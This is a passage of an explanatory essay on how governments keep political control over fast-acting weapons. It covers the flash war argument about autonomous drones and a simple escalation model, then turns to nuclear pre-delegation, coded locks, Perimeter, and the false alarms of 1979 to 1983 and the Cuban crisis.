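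### When leaders can reach too far

Simonetti and Tripodi warn that connecting political leaders too closely to the fighting creates its own risks. Modern networks let a leader watch a distant battlefield and speak to the people on it with hardly any delay. A commander who used to give guidance can then direct individual moves instead. The headquarters in between may fall out of use, along with the qualified staff who would have explained an order's likely effects. Simonetti and Tripodi also fear that leaders might start preventive wars because the technology makes doing so look easy.

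Their argument is mostly about doctrine, and they offer little data on how often leaders interfere. The standard example comes from Vietnam, where Johnson and a few advisers chose bombing targets over lunch on Tuesdays. Many officers blamed the practice for an ineffective campaign. But Johnson wanted to avoid bringing China into the war, and China did not enter it as it had in Korea, so the meddling may have helped his political aim. It also took up the president's attention with individual targets, leaving him less time to consider whether the bombing was achieving his aims.

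Trump's post about mine-laying boats is a milder version, since he was writing rules of engagement in public by announcing on social media which boats the navy should shoot. He can issue and change such rules quickly, so the link between political aims and military action is in one sense very strong. But the official's wider version of the rule suggests that somebody still had to work out what captains should do about boats Trump hadn't mentioned.

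Technology doesn't determine how closely leaders manage their forces. According to CSIS, volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew to meet the needs of front-line units, with no plan to let a commander manage the whole force in detail. But a minister who wanted to manage a force that way could use the same kind of network.

Machine speed changes what leaders are tempted to control. In 2020, Simonetti and Tripodi reasonably expected that a person would keep the decision phase even as machines took over observing and acting. If a machine takes over that phase too, a leader can no longer direct tactics during the fighting, but he can still change the machine's settings. After a morning of bad news, a minister in the capital with access to the orchestration software could widen the target types for every drone in the strait at once. When Johnson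 picked a bad target, staff officers and pilots had to carry out his choice, and some of them could object. A changed setting would reach the whole fleet without review by anyone who knew the local waters.

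## How could fighting between machines outrun the people in charge?

A single delegated system can fail its government because of bad settings or false information about events. Two opposing systems can also, by responding to each other, bring about a war that neither government wanted, even if each does exactly what its government authorised.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, did much to spread the worry that military software could react to an enemy's software so fast that commanders would only find out afterwards. He called one part of his book *Army of None* "Flash War", after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes.

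In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer describe how fighting between machines might start. Both want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They imagine a severe political crisis in which each side thinks war may break out and has swarms of armed drones close to the other's. The software must react to any sign of attack within a split second, by evading or by firing before it loses its own drones. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. They argue that nobody could test such an encounter beforehand, because each side can run trials only with its own swarm.

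They limit the claim to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons, and even then they don't think swarms necessarily lead to escalation.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, examined this question in *When Speed Kills* (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a notice of his talk on the subject, says autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence, crises and wartime escalation. Horowitz treats the speed of these weapons and the loss of human control over them as separate characteristics. An interceptor missile is extremely fast, but it does one thing that somebody has authorised. A sea mine can lie still for years with nobody in control of it. The flash war argument depends on weapons being both fast and outside human control.

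Governments might accept that combination because people are slow. In 2016 Robert Work, quoted by Altmann and Sauer, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete.

### Schelling on haste

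The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this pressure in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He used "premium on haste" to mean the advantage, if war comes, of striking first or of being quick to strike second. In a passage that Athenarium quotes, he called it "undoubtedly the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces".

In Schelling's argument, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces in long extracts, war can break out even if neither government wants it. The danger arises when whoever strikes first can destroy much of the other's force, as in Schelling's example of a single aircraft that can destroy 45 others on an airfield. If leaders on one side think the other side is about to find the suspense unbearable, they have more reason to strike at once. The other side can work this out too, which gives it more reason to strike, so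 alarm grows without any new quarrel. Schelling concluded that the likelihood of war depends less on the number of weapons than on how much a government gains by striking first and how much it loses by holding back in the hope of peace.

A fast response doesn't solve the problem. A force that can launch within fifteen minutes may deter an attack, but when a warning is ambiguous, its owner must choose between reacting, which might start a war by mistake, and waiting, which might mean losing the force. Schelling preferred weapons that could survive an attack, because their owner can take a few minutes to check, and an enemy who knows this can be calmer too. Both sides can then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait". Schelling had already argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed.

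Schelling describes leaders who decide in a hurry, whereas in a flash war machines would exchange fire without any further human decision. Haste matters to the argument mainly because it gives each government a reason to delegate decisions to machines.

It's less clear that drones increase the premium on haste. Altmann and Sauer think they do, because swarms are cheap, risk no soldiers and are hard to defend against, which favours attacking first. Ukraine demonstrated this in June 2025, when it smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy bombers parked on airfields. But drones that fit in a lorry are also easy to scatter and hide, so an enemy would struggle to destroy them in a first strike. By Schelling's test, their owner can wait. The pressure to attack first falls on whoever depends on a few airfields or large ships.

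### Two booksellers and a textbook

A 2011 pricing accident on Amazon shows how two ordinary rules can produce a result that nobody intended. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would buy profnath's copy if a customer was willing to pay extra for a seller with better ratings.

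Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 and then by 1.270589, a combined increase of about 27%. The reported prices fit this closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's first observed price as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds would multiply that by 10.78, to about $23.70 million. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which is enough time for ten daily rounds, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

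Profnath's rule always set its price slightly below its rival's, yet the price kept rising. With bordeebook's rule unchanged, profnath could have stopped the growth only by charging more than about 21.3% less than its rival. Nobody could have discovered this by studying profnath's program alone. Similarly, a navy might set its drones to answer every attack with slightly less force than they received and still end up in a growing fight.

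The loop was also slow. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* noted that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, which kept the spiral from getting completely out of control. If they had checked once a second, the rise that Eisen watched for ten days would have taken ten seconds.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the price was back up to $237.19 four days later. The rise was slower than before, since four rounds at the old rate would have taken the price to about $349, but it suggests that the reset hadn't removed the cause. A reader commented below Anderson's post that he hoped this wouldn't happen with weapon systems.

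Altmann and Sauer cite a book that sellers' algorithms priced absurdly high as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms are real. It is good evidence of that, but it reveals little about war because the stakes were so low. Nobody bought the book at that price, and the seller that cut its price lost nothing by doing so. In war, a frigate may be lost if its drones stop firing while the neighbour's continue.

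### The arithmetic of an exchange

The same multiplication can describe an exchange of fire. This model uses invented numbers for illustration and can't predict how a real clash would go.

Suppose that side A answers whatever it receives with *a* times as much force, and side B answers with *b* times as much. The growth factor, *g*, is how much stronger or weaker the fighting becomes after each side has answered the other once:

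g = a × b

After *n* rounds:

intensity = starting level × gⁿ

The number of rounds depends on intervention time, which is the time from the first sign of trouble until a human order to stop takes effect:

n = intervention time ÷ length of one round

If the neighbour's drones respond with 1.25 times the intensity they receive and the frigate's with 0.88 times, the growth factor is 1.1. The table shows intensity as a multiple of the starting level, assuming ten-second rounds.

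| Growth factor | After one minute (6 rounds) | After five minutes (30 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1.268 (the booksellers' figure) | 4.2 | about 1,250 |

With a growth factor of 0.9, the fighting dies out before anyone intervenes. With a factor of 1.1, its intensity doubles about every 73 seconds. If a government needs one minute to stop it, the fighting will be less than twice as intense as when it began, but if the government needs five minutes, it will be 17 times as intense.

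Each safeguard changes a different part of this calculation. Faster human decisions reduce the number of rounds before people intervene. This works well when rounds last ten seconds, but much less well when they last one second, because even one minute then allows 60 rounds and a 300-fold rise.

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when it crosses a measured limit. If it lengthened each round from ten seconds to twenty, five minutes would hold 15 rounds instead of 30, and the rise would be about fourfold instead of 17-fold. A complete pause would stop the rounds while people worked out what was happening.

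An escalation threshold is a point that a system may not pass without approval from a higher level. It limits how strongly one side can reply. In the model, a limit on one side is enough to stop escalation on both, because the enemy only responds to what it receives. A real enemy might exploit that limit instead.

Rules of engagement and machine settings can change the multipliers, for example by requiring weaker replies. Of these measures, only this one can bring the growth factor below one, so that the fighting dies out on its own. But a government sets only its own multiplier and has to guess the enemy's, which a software update may have changed the night before.

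### What the model leaves out

The model has no limit on ammunition. If each round of fighting lasts one second and is 1.1 times as intense as the one before, the fighting becomes 2.6 trillion times as intense in five minutes. This is unrealistic, because two frigates would run out of ammunition long before then. At best, the model describes the early part of a clash, when both sides still have plenty to fire.

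The formula also treats every reply as immediate, although weapons take time to arrive, and it keeps the multipliers constant. In practice, a government may choose to absorb a blow, and programmers may write software that replies once and then stops. Such restraint could end an exchange that would continue forever under the formula, and anger could prolong one that would otherwise die out.

The model also leaves out how fighting starts. It multiplies the existing level of fighting by a growth factor, so two systems that begin at peace would stay at peace. In practice, a misidentified attack, such as the sunlight that looks like a rocket, can start a fight when no one has fired. Another mistake could restart a fight that had almost died out. A growth factor below one is therefore less reassuring if the sensors often make errors.

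The American political scientist Richard Smoke held that escalation happens when someone crosses a limit that both sides recognise, whatever the size of the act. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, applies his idea to a clash on 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel destroyed it and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus in reply, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened.

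The choice of targets shows how the fighting escalated that day better than the number of bombs does. The targets went from a drone to a base, then to an aircraft with people in it, and then to defences near a capital city. The Forge argues that using a drone tempted Iran into a risk it wouldn't have taken with a crewed aircraft. That may be right, but people chose the later steps, and the clash lasted long enough for an outside power to help end it. Retaliation can therefore escalate without machine speed. If the same steps took a minute, there would probably be no time for people to choose each one or for an outside power to help.

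### Why there may never be a flash war

No flash war is known to have happened. On the narrower question of whether AI makes nuclear forces more dangerous, Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is too little evidence to decide, and that one can argue logically for either answer.

The absence of a case counts for less because the conditions for one have rarely existed. Ships have carried automatic guns for over forty years, but when a Phalanx shoots down a missile, the enemy's software has nothing to shoot at in return. In the model, the Phalanx's reply has a strength of zero. The loop closes only when a system also fires back at whoever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems can already target the source of incoming fire, which the rules in the example forbid the frigate to do. Autonomous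 attack drones are newer, and the ones in Zaporizhzhia weren't responding to an opposing swarm.

A stronger objection is that commanders dislike weapons they can't control. Horowitz writes that militaries want their systems to work, and that leaders generally avoid limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. American worries about testing AI in critical systems have already slowed its adoption. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, since officers have good reason to keep a person involved if a swarm might destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could stop it.

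But this caution works best against faults that appear in trials. A swarm could pass every test its owner can devise, because the growth factor also depends on the enemy's software. Caution also depends on how vulnerable a state is. Horowitz expects nuclear states that are confident they could strike back after an attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and more vulnerable ones to find automation more tempting. The same is probably true of conventional forces. A navy that expects to lose its ships in the first ten minutes may prefer a weapon it only partly controls to being unable to respond.

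Fear of an accident may keep the peace. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling argued that some instability could make governments more careful, as a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if its passengers tend to squabble. A minister who fears a flash war may decide not to send the drones into the strait. Once he has sent them, his fear can't affect what they do unless he has kept a way to call them back.

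### Where decisions set the pace

Faster decisions speed up a fight only when decision-making is the main source of delay. If a weapon takes twenty minutes to arrive, giving the order to fire nine seconds sooner barely changes how quickly the damage grows.

Cyber operations come closest to the flash war scenario. A command crosses a network in a fraction of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from deciding what to send. Two programs that probed and disabled each other's computers could complete hundreds of rounds before an officer had read the first alert. Still, an attacker can usually do serious damage only to systems it has already found a way into, which limits what an instant reply can hit. The reply may also hit the wrong country, because attackers often work through other people's computers. Electronic warfare can be just as fast, but its effects tend to end when the attack does,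 so the shore radar works again once the frigate stops jamming it.

Whether drone attacks could outrun the people in charge depends heavily on distance. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so the model's ten-second rounds would fit swarms roughly that close together. At five kilometres, the flight takes three minutes. If each side waited to be hit before replying, a five-minute intervention time would allow fewer than two rounds.

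But software can retaliate as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting for a hit. If both sides do this, they could have all their drones in the air before the first one arrives. Flight time then doesn't limit how many weapons they send, but it does leave a few minutes to call the drones back if the enemy hasn't jammed their radio link.

Missiles usually leave more time. Altmann and Sauer give flight times of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles, and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but a government that seems to be under attack can use those minutes to check whether the attack is real. Replying instantly gains it little unless waiting would mean losing its own missiles on the ground. In that case, the danger comes more from Schelling's premium on haste and from frightened leaders than from two programs reacting to each other. Automation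 might even help, because, as Horowitz points out, software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think.

Short distances remove much of that advantage. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would cross it in about 140 seconds, leaving the frigate there little time to respond. Schelling thought 1914 would have gone very differently if a hundred miles of rough water had separated each country from the enemy it feared most, because the defender would have had the advantage and nobody would have needed to rush.

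A fast clash could also start a slower and larger one. Horowitz notes that nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share command systems, so even a conventional conflict can put nuclear forces at risk. Suppose two programs fought for a few seconds over a military network and one knocked out a warning radar. The country that owned the radar might take this as preparation for a missile attack. Its leaders would have time to talk, but they would be trying to explain damage that no person on either side had decided to cause.

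## How did nuclear states keep political control of weapons that had to be ready in minutes?

Governments had to control weapons that act within minutes, long before anyone worried about drone swarms. By about 1960 a missile could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in half an hour, so leaders had only minutes to make the choice Schelling described: act on a doubtful warning or wait. If they waited, they could lose their communications and members of their government as well as their weapons.

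Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other, a conflict that the American political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. For example, a coded lock that stops a mutinous officer also stops a loyal one if everyone who knew the code is dead. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians keep far tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the American nuclear force, wrote that politicians had asked their commanders "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

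No state solved the dilemma. Each combined several devices, which differ most in what happens when nobody can reach the leader.

### Orders written in advance

Pre-delegation means giving subordinates or machines permission in advance to use force under stated conditions. President Eisenhower first gave such permission in the mid-1950s, for the use of nuclear weapons in air defence over American territory, and later extended it to other cases. Burr (2001) published the detailed instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

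A few top commanders held this authority, including the heads of American forces in Europe and of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When they had no time or no means to consult the president, they could use nuclear weapons if an enemy launched a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Burr points out that the assault abroad didn't have to be nuclear. If Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons. His authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

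Eisenhower tightened several drafts of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority by accident or because of bad information, and he told the Pentagon to brief the commanders in person on their letter and spirit. At a meeting in June 1958, according to notes that Feaver and Geers quote, he recalled Clausewitz's point that war is a political act and that civil authorities would therefore seek control.

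But the arrangement depended on the commanders' honesty. As Feaver and Geers explain, an officer who may act if he hears nothing from Washington must have everything he needs to issue a launch order that looks genuine, so nobody below him can tell whether the conditions for acting have been met. One of these commanders, Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, had his own view of when to act. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

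The instructions also became outdated. They referred to "Sino-Soviet forces", as if Moscow and Beijing would fight together. The two governments fell out in the early 1960s, but in October 1968 the United States still had a plan for a full nuclear response against both countries if the president was dead or missing. Under that plan, a Soviet attack could have led American officers to destroy China as well. President Johnson's advisers recommended that month that he change it.

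The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions in 1976, and it is not publicly known whether any remain. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states make a crisis more dangerous if, early on, they give lower commanders the ability to launch.

### Locks, and bombers that turned back

Coded locks shift the balance towards "never" by guarding against unauthorized use. In 1960 a group from Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. These keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held higher up the chain of command. The people who have the bomb therefore can't use it alone. A leader can withhold the code until the last moment,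 but the locks give no further control once the code is released.

Locks conflict with pre-delegation, because a commander who may act without the president must already have the codes. They also bothered officers who worried more about a weapon failing to fire when ordered than about one being used without authorization. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using that code. American missile submarines went without comparable locks for decades because the Navy feared that a submarine that lost communications might never receive a code.

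SAC found a better compromise for its bombers, a procedure it first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". Bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and fly towards the Soviet Union, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A general could therefore save his aircraft from destruction on the ground without committing the president to anything, and the president had several hours to learn whether the enemy attack was real. Crews would also turn back if their radios failed, so an enemy could stop the bombers by jamming the order.

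### Deciding before the warheads land

Missiles in known silos are easy targets, so from the 1970s American planners prepared an option to launch them while Soviet missiles were still in the air. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, says its purpose is to deter a first strike that might destroy most of the nuclear force and its command system and kill the president.

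The table gives rough times for an attack by land-based missiles. The warning sequence comes from Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The radar warning times come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The launch time is Blair's estimate that American missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order.

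| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet missiles leave their silos |
| about 1 | Satellites detect the heat of their motors |
| 1 to 5 | Officers at four command posts compare data and call in more senior people |
| about 15 | Ground radars begin to track the missiles |
| about 25 | Last moment for the president to order a launch |
| about 30 | The first warheads arrive |

Planners couldn't count on the president having the almost twenty minutes this seems to leave. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner and might destroy the radars and command posts. Aides also had to find the president and explain his options. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff and later defense secretary, put the time for the decision itself at three to seven minutes.

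Only the president could order the launch. He would have to order it on the evidence of sensors, before anything had exploded, and could not undo it afterwards.

Fast communications could not make up for uncertain warning data. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, because a radar had reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing officers repeat that they had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track. Hart and Goldwater later identified the object as an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have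 put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

Winnefeld proposes delaying the response, so that a president under attack need not launch on early warning alone. This works only if enough weapons and enough of the command system survive to carry out the order. Submarines at sea make it fairly easy to ensure that enough weapons survive. Ensuring that enough of the command system survives is harder, and Britain and the Soviet Union each developed an unusual way to deal with this problem.

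### When the capital goes silent

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government and nobody with authority is left to give him orders. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The prime minister's options are said to include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to use his own judgement. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

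These letters of last resort are a form of pre-delegation, but they avoid one of its worst faults because each new government has to decide again. The prime minister also writes them in peacetime, without time pressure. Otherwise, the system relies on trust in the Royal Navy. British submarine crews need no code from London to fire, so a captain with enough accomplices could physically launch without permission.

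The Soviet leadership feared that an American strike would kill it before it could respond, and in the mid-1980s its armed forces brought in Perimeter, often nicknamed "Dead Hand". As *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors once somebody had switched it on. If these indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, those officers could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

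Perimeter was therefore partly automatic. Machines would establish that the leaders were gone, and a few officers would make the final choice. The American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed its designers for *The Dead Hand* (2009), found that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. It is less clear how much choice the officers really had, because they would have been underground after an apparent nuclear attack, with a procedure to follow and nobody to ask.

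Blair was uneasy that Perimeter relied on so much automation and so few people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, saw it as a safeguard against haste. A leader who received a doubtful warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Both men may be right, because Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on a false alarm but added a small chance that the bunker crew would act on faulty sensors and a broken cable. A surviving leader could still stop the process by making contact. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

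### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

False alarms tested these arrangements. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing the software on its computers, and newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

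The defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed over 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected nothing. Officers noticed the mismatch within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

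Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* mentions preliminary launch warnings to missile crews. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

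A worn-out 46-cent computer chip was the suspected cause of the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later many more. SAC's bomber crews were starting their engines within about two minutes. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing, so the officers who had to assess the warning couldn't see what their computer was sending out.

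Brown's timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) shows 200 missiles appearing on the Pentagon's display twelve minutes after SAC's first false reading. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off because the Pentagon had called a high-level conference, even though the senators found that the duty officer had called it partly to settle the matter. The episode lasted about 32 minutes. It ended because the satellites and radars showed no sign of missiles, and because the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. Engineers then installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same error on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

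Gates later recounted that on one of these nights Odom rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time and said that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski hadn't woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. The hour and the jump in the missile count fit 3 June 1980 at least as well, and Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so some details may be wrong.

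The Soviet case is the most famous and the least well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarms. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how tense the moment was, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Soviet fighters had also shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

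Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite centre, decided in under five minutes that the warning was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing in the minutes that followed. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* calls his decision largely a guess.

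Petrov's contribution was to tell his superiors that the warning was wrong. Writers often say he saved the world by not reporting it, but according to Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. He had no authority to launch anything, and several people above him would have had to agree to a launch. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

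### Three episodes from the Cuban crisis

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, but in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, both governments were trying hard to control forces already close to fighting.

During the blockade of Cuba, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to know exactly what the navy would do when it met a Soviet ship. He saw the blockade as a message from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and didn't want a captain to confuse that message by sinking a ship. In the best-known version of the exchange, Admiral George Anderson waved a manual at him, said the navy had run blockades since the 18th century, and suggested that McNamara go back to his office. That version comes largely from McNamara and his deputy. Anderson remembered a good-humoured remark rather than a confrontation. The two men do seem to have disagreed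 about whether the details of a blockade were a professional matter for the navy or a political one.

McNamara's attention to detail didn't prevent the most dangerous encounter at sea. He had told Kennedy's advisers about a procedure for signaling submarines to surface by dropping small practice charges near them. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals, but Soviet captains later said they had never received it. No one in Washington knew that each of the submarines carried a nuclear torpedo.

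On 27 October American destroyers dropped charges around one of the Soviet submarines, B-59. It was very hot on board, the batteries were low, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said in 2002 that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's telling, Savitsky calmed down after talking to his political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Arkhipov said the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew over it firing their guns and dropping flares, which the captain could have mistaken for an attack. The witnesses' accounts don't agree on enough to support the popular claim that launching needed three officers'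 votes and that Arkhipov cast the only "no".

The same day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. Because of the crisis alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Their pilots had orders not to use them without permission, but Sagan found little that would physically have stopped a pilot from firing one. The fighters never met, and Maultsby glided home almost out of fuel. McNamara learned of the flight when it was nearly over. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his side could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

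The flight was routine, nobody had disobeyed orders, and the people managing the crisis hadn't thought to cancel it. By then Kennedy was following individual ships, but he could not follow everything that large forces did under standing orders.

### Did the safeguards work?

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses such episodes to argue, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly linked. Parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned, and tight links leave little time to stop a failure before it spreads. Adding safety devices makes this worse if the devices themselves interact. SAC kept a bomber circling over Thule in Greenland so that if the early-warning radar there went off the air, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the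 base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had crashed on the base and a bomb had detonated, SAC would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

Sagan also doubts that organisations learn much from near misses. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. It was a false alarm, raised because a test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD again mistook a simulation for a real attack.

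Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) considered the two superpowers together. Each side's sensors watched the other's forces, so when one side raised its alert, the other could see it and might raise its own. Each precaution could prompt another from the enemy before anyone had fired. Bracken compared this to the mobilisations of 1914. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a false alarm might set off such a chain of reactions through Soviet duty officers. One official replied that he hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards as the Americans.

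Brown concluded from the November alarm that the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade, and had left human judgement free to override the computers. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that SAC's commander had to be able to start his bombers' engines on poor evidence because the planes had only a few minutes to escape, and that many further steps lay between starting the engines and attacking.

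Their figures partly support them. From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about ambiguous signals and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four of these led to the next level, and none to the highest, which would have included the president. An effective filter should produce this pattern. But by June 1980, Brown was telling Carter that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

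The record is good evidence that an isolated false alarm in calm times is unlikely to start a war. It is much weaker evidence about alarms in a crisis, because few serious ones have happened then. Officers in 1979 and 1980 doubted the warnings on their screens partly because a sudden Soviet attack made no political sense. Sagan points out that the same errors might have had a worse outcome during a confrontation or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Both sides can accept that independent sensors and sceptical people kept the known false alarms from escalating. They disagree about how often these safeguards would fail, and nobody has the data to settle it.

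### Loosening control on purpose

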